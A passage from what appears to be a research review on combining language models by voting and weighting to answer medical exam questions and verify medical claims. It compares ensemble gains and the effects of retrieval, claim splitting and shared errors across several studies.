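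The other version learns separate weights for different types of question. A medical language model turns each question into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts the embeddings into 5 to 12 groups of similar questions, depending on the dataset. In one group of factual questions from MedMCQA, MedAlpaca and Llama 2 each received about 35% of the weight and MedLlama received 13%. In a group of questions with detailed patient histories, MedLlama received 44%.

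| | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest member | 26.1% | 86.1% | 23.6% |
| Best member | 32.0% | 95.3% | 37.3% |
| Weighted vote | 35.8% | 96.2% | 37.3% |
| Weights by question type | 38.0% | 96.4% | 38.1% |

The 6.0-point gain on MedMCQA is large, but guessing would score 25% on that test and about 20% on the five-option version of MedQA used in the study. In preliminary tests on 200 questions from each set, GPT-4 alone scored 71% on MedMCQA and 66.5% on MedQA. The ensemble therefore scored higher than its members but far below GPT-4.

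Some of the figures are also difficult to reconcile. MedAlpaca scored 70% on the 200-question sample from MedQA but 37.3% on the full test set, a gap far too wide to be sampling error. The formula gives a negative adjustment to any model that is right less than half the time. All four models fall below that threshold on MedMCQA, yet the weights that Yang and colleagues show are positive. The published description is probably incomplete, so the exact gains are weak evidence.

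### When a vote gains accuracy

Two more studies help show when voting works. In *PersianMedQA*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested voting on 5,236 questions from Iranian medical examinations. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* pooled 25 answers to each of 203 questions, five from each of five models. The table adds their results to those above. The average member's accuracy is calculated from the individual scores for LLM-Synergy and for the groups from Nananukul and Kejriwal's test and the gastroenterology study.

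| Ensemble | Average member | Best member | Ensemble | Gain over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Synergy on MedMCQA | 29.3% | 32.0% | 38.0% | +6.0 |
| Five open models, Iranian questions | 67.9% | 70.4% | 73.7% | +3.3 |
| Six larger models, four question sets | 85.9% | 88.3% | 89.0% | +0.7 |
| Three best models, Iranian questions | 80.8% | 83.1% | 83.4% | +0.3 |
| Five models, gastroenterology | 78.1% | 84.0% | 84.2% | +0.2 |
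| Three Claude models, Iranian questions | 68.4% | 77.8% | 77.7% | −0.1 |
| Six smaller models, four question sets | 77.2% | 86.8% | 85.1% | −1.7 |
| Three GPT models, Iranian questions | 70.4% | 83.1% | 80.3% | −2.8 |
| Three Google models, Iranian questions | 72.8% | 82.4% | 79.5% | −2.9 |

In the first four rows, the average member is 2 to 3 points behind the best one. All four ensembles gained accuracy, and the two with weaker members gained most. In the last four rows, the average member is 9 to 13 points behind, and none of the ensembles gained. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues attribute the poor results of the GPT, Google and Claude groups to each group's members coming from one family. The gaps in accuracy between members could account for much of the poor performance, since the ensemble of six smaller models from six different providers also lost accuracy.

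Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains why the gap matters by looking at two models. The weaker model can rescue a question if it is right and the stronger one is wrong. It can damage a question if it is wrong and the stronger one is right. If *r* and *d* are the shares of questions open to rescue and damage, and the stronger model leads by Δ, then

*d* = *r* + Δ.

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference in their scores. The stronger model's lead, Δ, therefore equals the share of questions the combination could damage (those only the stronger model gets right) minus the share it could rescue, *r* (those only the weaker model gets right). For the combination to gain, the fraction of possible rescues it achieves must be more than 1 + Δ/*r* times the fraction of possible damages it causes. This ignores the rare cases in which pooling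 changes an answer that both models got right or both got wrong.

On MedQA, Qwen 3.7 Plus leads Llama 3.1 8B by 27.2 points and is wrong on only 5.3% of questions. Adding Llama could correct at most those wrong answers, and for each one it could correct, it could make at least six right answers wrong. In LLM-Synergy's test on MedMCQA, Llama 2 led MedLlama by one point and was wrong on 68% of questions. If their errors were independent, adding MedLlama could correct Llama 2's answers on 21% of the questions and make them wrong on 22%, so a voting method that even modestly favored correct answers would do better than Llama 2 alone.

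Ali starts by assuming the models are independent, then multiplies the rescue share by a factor that shrinks as their correct answers overlap. He tested the theory on ten open-weight models, mainly with graduate-level science questions. A correlation adjusted for the models' accuracies explained 67% of the variation in gains on the main question set. The ordinary correlation explained at most 9% on any set, so a low ordinary correlation between two models' errors is not by itself a reason to combine them.

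### From listed options to a single claim

These results apply only partly to claim verification, because exam questions come with answer options that help a model, and a single claim does not. When Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash only the four options, without the question, it was right 35.6% of the time instead of the 25% expected from guessing. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* changed only the correct option in 68 questions, replacing it with "None of the other answers", and the accuracy of six models fell by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. Some of their original answers must have depended on recognizing the right option or finding it the most plausible of those listed.

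Listed options also make voting more effective, because wrong votes can split among several options. Suppose three independent models are each right 40% of the time on four-option questions, and their wrong answers fall evenly on the other three options. A vote that settles ties at random is right 44.8% of the time. On true-or-false claims, every wrong vote supports the same verdict, so a vote among three models that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting could therefore improve results in LLM-Synergy even with model accuracies of around 30%, because the questions had listed options.

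Small models also seem to lose more of their apparent knowledge when they judge claims instead of answering exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on MedQA with four options, more than halfway from guessing to a perfect score. A compressed version scored 56.4% on MedClaim, about an eighth of the way.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) connect the two tasks most directly in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They turned each of 4,183 MedMCQA questions into two true-or-false items, one proposing the correct answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong one, without listing the other options. Twelve models judged all 8,366 items. The best, GPT-5-chat, was right 83.1% of the time.

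The method for choosing an ensemble adds one model at a time, picking whichever gives the most new information about the correct verdict. The system then looks up which verdict was more often correct when the models had answered in the same pattern before, rather than counting votes. It learned these patterns from 80% of the items, which gave it thousands of labelled examples, and then judged the rest. On single medical claims, the best five-model ensemble was right 83.7% of the time, only about half a point more than GPT-5-chat, the best single model. An ensemble of the five most accurate models scored 83.0%.

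Turkmen and colleagues trace this limit to shared errors. They give each model an underlying tendency to err on each item, and the average correlation between these tendencies was 0.55. (This measure runs higher than a correlation between right-or-wrong scores.) If a very large group of models all had an error rate *e* and a correlation *ρ*, the group's error rate would approach

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*ρ*),

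where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At GPT-5-chat's error rate of 16.9% and a correlation of 0.55, the limit is about 10%, however many models vote. Models from the same provider had correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 and models from different providers 0.4 to 0.5. Mixing providers therefore helped more here than in the language-inference tests, where it made little difference.

The result for a first choice is similar when the questions have no answer options. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, five models each listed possible diagnoses for written cases. The combined list was more likely than any single model's list to include the right diagnosis among its top five, but its first choice was only about as accurate as the best model's. A verdict on a claim depends on picking the right answer, which pooling did little to improve.

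Voting among open models has nonetheless beaten individual closed models on at least one medical task outside examinations. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* tested how well models grade the severity of complications after liver surgery. A majority vote of the open-weight models was right on 78.6% of cases, more than any single model, open or proprietary. Adding GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to the vote raised its accuracy to 79.4%. The letters contained the facts of each case, so gaps in the smaller models' medical knowledge probably mattered less than when they answer from memory.

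## Specialist knowledge and evidence in checking medical claims

Merging arguments from Llama, Mistral and Phi made GPT-4o mini less accurate on MedClaim, and Ng and colleagues suggested that the small models knew too little medicine. The obvious remedies are to use members trained on medical text, give the members evidence to read, or use a stronger general model. How well each works depends largely on whether the judge has a source text to check the claim against.

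### Medical models weighted by verdict

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to check medical answers against retrieved passages. A language model first splits each answer into single claims. Three medical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Med-Qwen2, Med42 and Meditron3) then assign probabilities to three verdicts: the passages support the claim ("entail"), contradict it, or do neither ("neutral"). Ji and colleagues trained all three models on verdicts from GPT-4.1.

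The models are good at different verdicts, so each model has a separate weight for each verdict. The weight is the model's F1 score for that verdict divided by the sum of all three models' F1 scores for it. For the "contradict" verdict, F1 combines the share of a model's "contradict" verdicts that are right with the share of contradicted claims that it finds.

For example, the models' test scores for "contradict" are 42.4 for Med-Qwen2, 27.3 for Med42 and 23.4 for Meditron3, which would give weights of 0.46, 0.29 and 0.25. Their scores for "neutral" are almost equal, so each model's weight for that label would be about a third. Suppose Med-Qwen2 gives a claim a probability of 0.80 for "contradict" and 0.15 for "neutral", while the other two each give 0.25 for "contradict" and 0.65 for "neutral". A majority vote would give "neutral", two to one. The weighted probabilities are 0.50 for "contradict"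 and 0.48 for "neutral", so the ensemble's verdict is "contradict".

| | Accuracy | F1, entail | F1, neutral | F1, contradict | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42 | 85.6% | 50.3 | 94.5 | 27.3 | 57.4 |
| Med-Qwen2 | 83.7% | 40.1 | 94.9 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| Meditron3 | 81.2% | 46.3 | 92.9 | 23.4 | 54.2 |
| Weighted ensemble | 87.4% | 52.8 | 95.0 | 41.3 | 63.0 |

The last column is recalculated from the three before it because the averages printed by Ji and colleagues don't match the individual scores. The printed averages put Med42 ahead of the ensemble.

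The ensemble beat its best member by 1.8 points in accuracy, but it was slightly worse than Med-Qwen2 at finding contradictions, the errors most likely to harm a patient. High accuracy is also easy to reach on this test, because the scores imply that about 80% of the claims were neutral, and a checker that always answered "neutral" would be right that often. When Ji and colleagues ran the ensemble on full answers, it labelled 53% to 67% of the claims as supported, a very different mix from the test set. They don't compare their weighted vote with an unweighted one, and weighting judges by accuracy barely improved Kohli's panel.

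The ensemble cannot beat GPT-4.1 on this test, because GPT-4.1's verdicts count as the correct answers. Its advantages are price and speed, at about $0.0004 and 0.3 seconds per claim, compared with $0.02 and 2.1 seconds for GPT-4.1. The value of matching GPT-4.1's verdicts depends on the claims. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 96.2% of claims about PubMedQA questions, but on only 32.1% of claims about medical questions posted on Reddit.

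### Training general models to read medical evidence

The members may not need to be medical models. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two general models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on 1.5 million pairs of a machine-written claim and a research abstract. They then tested the models on 14,274 claims, supplying the relevant article with each. Training raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 72.8% for the Llama model and from 51.5% to 73.2% for the Qwen model. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%.

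Faults in the test may hide some of the larger models' advantage. Two reviewers examined 200 of the trained models' errors and concluded that 139 involved a badly formed claim or a case where the model's answer was also acceptable. Even so, training clearly closed most of the gap when the model was given the evidence. Ji and colleagues did not train general models on the same GPT-4.1 verdicts, so their results don't show whether including medical models improved their ensemble.

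A panel of Llama 3.3 70B and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, produced the training labels for Med-V1. On 100 claims that people had also labelled, the panel's verdict matched theirs 74 times and Llama's alone matched 73 times. Again, the ensemble was not meaningfully better than its best member.

Jin, Fang and colleagues also ran the Llama version on about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines, comparing each with the article it cited. The model flagged 5% as contradicted by their source. Reviewers checked 100 of these flags and confirmed 32, so a person still has to review what the model flags.

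### General and medical models without a source

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained one factual error. The task was to detect whether a text contained an error and, if so, locate it. The table shows F1 scores for some of the models when they answered directly, without retrieved evidence.

| | Kind of model | Detecting an error | Locating it |
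|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals, average of three | – | 75.2 | 70.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | General, closed | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| XiaoYi | Medical, closed | 71.3 | 67.6 |
| o3 | General, closed | 68.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | General, open-weight | 69.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, open-weight | 68.5 | 60.5 |
| II-Medical-8B | Medical, open-weight | 63.6 | 29.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Medical, open-weight | 58.3 | 21.5 |

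The detection scores are weaker than they look, because flagging every text as wrong would score 66.7. Both small medical models scored below that, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 66.6. Locating the error is a harder test, and the small medical models did far worse on it than the large general ones.

There are two reasons for some caution about XiaoYi's strong result. Xunfei Healthcare, which makes the model, employs He and colleagues. The researchers also removed every text that seven leading models had all judged correctly. The seven included Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 but not XiaoYi, so the filter probably lowered those two models' scores more than XiaoYi's.

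A better test of medical training compares models built from the same base. Qwen2.5-32B scored 44.4 at locating errors. A version trained on 1,000 medical questions scored 50.8, while a version trained on 1,000 general reasoning examples scored 31.1. Medical training therefore helped this model, although its detection score after that training was still only 63.5.

Medical models do not always outperform the general models they came from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared such pairs on questions about appraising research articles and found a significant difference in only one pair. MedGemma scored well on examinations, but its scores fell sharply when the answer choices were hidden.

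Nobody appears to have replaced the general-purpose models in a claim-checking ensemble with medical specialists while keeping everything else the same. MArgE would be convenient for testing this, for example by replacing Llama 3.1 with Med42 and running MedClaim again. The choice of specialists would matter, because Med42 and Meditron3 both started from Llama models, and models with the same base tend to give the same wrong answers.

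### Debate makes over-flagging worse

He and colleagues also tried two multi-agent methods, in which several copies of one model discuss a text before giving a verdict. One is an ordinary debate, and the other, MDAgents, was designed for medicine and uses more agents on harder cases. Half of the texts contain an error, so accuracy can be calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| | Errors caught | Correct texts flagged as wrong | Accuracy |
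|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 75% | 58.1% |
| With debate | 96% | 84% | 55.6% |
| With MDAgents | 98% | 83% | 57.4% |
| With three retrieved texts | 87% | 49% | 68.9% |
| XiaoYi | 76% | 38% | 69.3% |
| With debate | 82% | 53% | 64.7% |
| With MDAgents | 85% | 56% | 64.6% |
| With three retrieved texts | 78% | 31% | 73.7% |

After discussion, the agents caught more errors but also flagged more correct texts as incorrect, and accuracy fell in all four cases. He and colleagues suggest that the group drifts towards "incorrect" because an agent visibly contributes by proposing a new error but not by agreeing that a text is correct. They saw the same shift in all five models they tested this way.

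### How finely to split a text

Many systems divide a long answer into the smallest possible claims and check each one individually. In medicine this can separate a statement from its reason. For example, a negative antibody test does not rule out a past hepatitis A infection, because the antibodies may no longer be detectable. Checking the two parts separately does not show whether the reason supports the statement. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, had annotators group 5,755 such claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 larger "snippets".

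Six models then judged the claims from memory. Iqbal and colleagues also used HealthFC, a dataset of short consumer health claims, and MedHallu, a dataset of correct and made-up answers to research questions. GPT-5.4 made the snippets for both. The scores are F1 for identifying false claims.

| | MedSNIP, minimal claims | MedSNIP, snippets | HealthFC, snippets | MedHallu, snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
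| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 40.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.0 | 38.9 | 69.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.4 | 40.1 | 68.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 33.1 | 69.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 27.8 | 61.0 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.4, a stronger general model, had a clear lead over the open-weight models only on MedHallu, where it was also the only model to score above 66.7, the result of calling every answer false. It led the best open-weight model by 3.0 points on the MedSNIP snippets, was level with Llama 70B on HealthFC, and scored below GPT-OSS 20B on minimal claims. Iqbal and colleagues did not combine the open-weight models' verdicts, so the results don't show whether a vote would have matched GPT-5.4 where it led.

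Human-made snippets improved all six models, four of them by a statistically significant amount. When GPT-5.4 made the snippets for the same answers, only GPT-5.4 itself improved significantly, and Llama 70B got significantly worse. Some of the benefit of the human-made snippets came from clearer wording, since the annotators also rewrote each snippet to make sense on its own. But when Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the minimal claims without grouping them, they recovered only about a quarter of the gain on claims that belonged together. This fits the guess that MArgE's one-sentence arguments are a poor format for medical cases.

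### When retrieved evidence helps

Retrieval gave the largest improvement in the experiment by He and colleagues, raising DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about 11 points and XiaoYi's by 4. However, the retrieved texts came from the same collection as the test items, so a search could often find a correct passage on the same point. When the researchers used medical journals and guidelines instead, only about a quarter of the gain in locating errors remained.

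Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested language models on 1,752 health claims from five datasets. The models had to say whether the evidence supported, contradicted or did not address each claim. They averaged a macro-F1 of 33.1 with the claim alone, 34.3 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed (a database of medical research), and 64.8 with the datasets' own reference evidence. The models could evidently use good evidence, but the search rarely found it. Where the source article was known, it appeared in the top ten results only 22% of the time.

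The average combines very different results from individual datasets. Retrieval raised the score from 11.8 to 50.2 on PubMedQA, where the search usually found the source article, and from 29.1 to 48.6 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. It lowered the score from 45.3 to 40.8 on HealthVer and from 25.7 to 22.4 on PUBHEALTH, a set drawn largely from public health news. An abstract on a related subject can sound authoritative without showing whether the claim is true, and checking a news claim may require a guideline or an official statement instead.

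Small biomedical classifiers gave the most accurate verdicts in this study. The best scored 56.0 from the claim alone, compared with 48.3 for the best language model that Deka and Singh trained to write both evidence and a verdict. The classifiers learned from more than 14,000 labelled examples, so they may have picked up which wording tends to go with which label and might do less well on claims from other sources.

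Iqbal and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both web search and PubMed, with up to five rounds of searching. On their test claims, the F1 score was 49.7 with retrieval and 49.1 without. It rose to 55.2 when they kept only the 61% of claims on which the model was most confident, but those claims may have been easier. They also tried using the retrieval system's answer when it was confident and GPT-5.4's ordinary answer when it was not. This improved the development results, but the improvement did not hold up on the test claims.

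### Several reports of one trial

Good evidence still does not help if the models combine it wrongly. One clinical trial often produces several papers, and a later paper from the same trial is not independent confirmation of the first. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models take this into account. For the claim that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent, the models first saw a report from the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial, ARISE.

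When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts on each of three such claims. But when weighing the evidence, it counted the later report from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts on each claim. It recognized exact repeats every time. Qwen3-4B made the same mistake on two of the claims and Ministral-3-8B on one, although both had identified the independent trial. These are a few selected cases and don't show how common the error is.

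Krishna and colleagues then told the models to group reports by trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, but Qwen and Gemma 3 still made the error every time. The instruction also corrected Ministral on one of these claims, about lung cancer treatment. A majority vote of Qwen, Gemma and Ministral on that claim would still have been wrong, by three votes to none before the instruction and two to one after it.

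When every model in an ensemble gives the same wrong verdict, neither a majority vote nor a weighted vote can correct it. Adding more models with the same error only makes the verdict look better supported. Agreement among models that learned from the same papers is not independent confirmation, just as agreement among several reports of one trial is not.

Merging arguments has the same weakness. In MArgE, a supporting argument based on a second report of the same trial could change the verdict, just as a repeated argument can. Fusing similar arguments might not prevent this, because the two reports can describe different results in different words.

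Correcting an error that all the models share requires information or a rule from outside the ensemble. Ji and colleagues let a database of medical relations overrule their three models. In their example, the models gave a support score of 0.93 to the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, because the retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous complication. The database lowered the score to 0.18. Ji and colleagues report that people agreed with 63.4% of the verdicts before the database changed them and 69.8% after. The two figures cannot both be right, because a person can agree with at most one of the two conflicting verdicts on each claim, so the percentages should add up to no more than 100.

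The outside rule for repeated reports of the same trial could be simple. Most clinical trials have a registration number, which a program could use to group the papers before any model reads them. This would not depend on Qwen or Gemma following an instruction, as the approach that Krishna and colleagues tried did.
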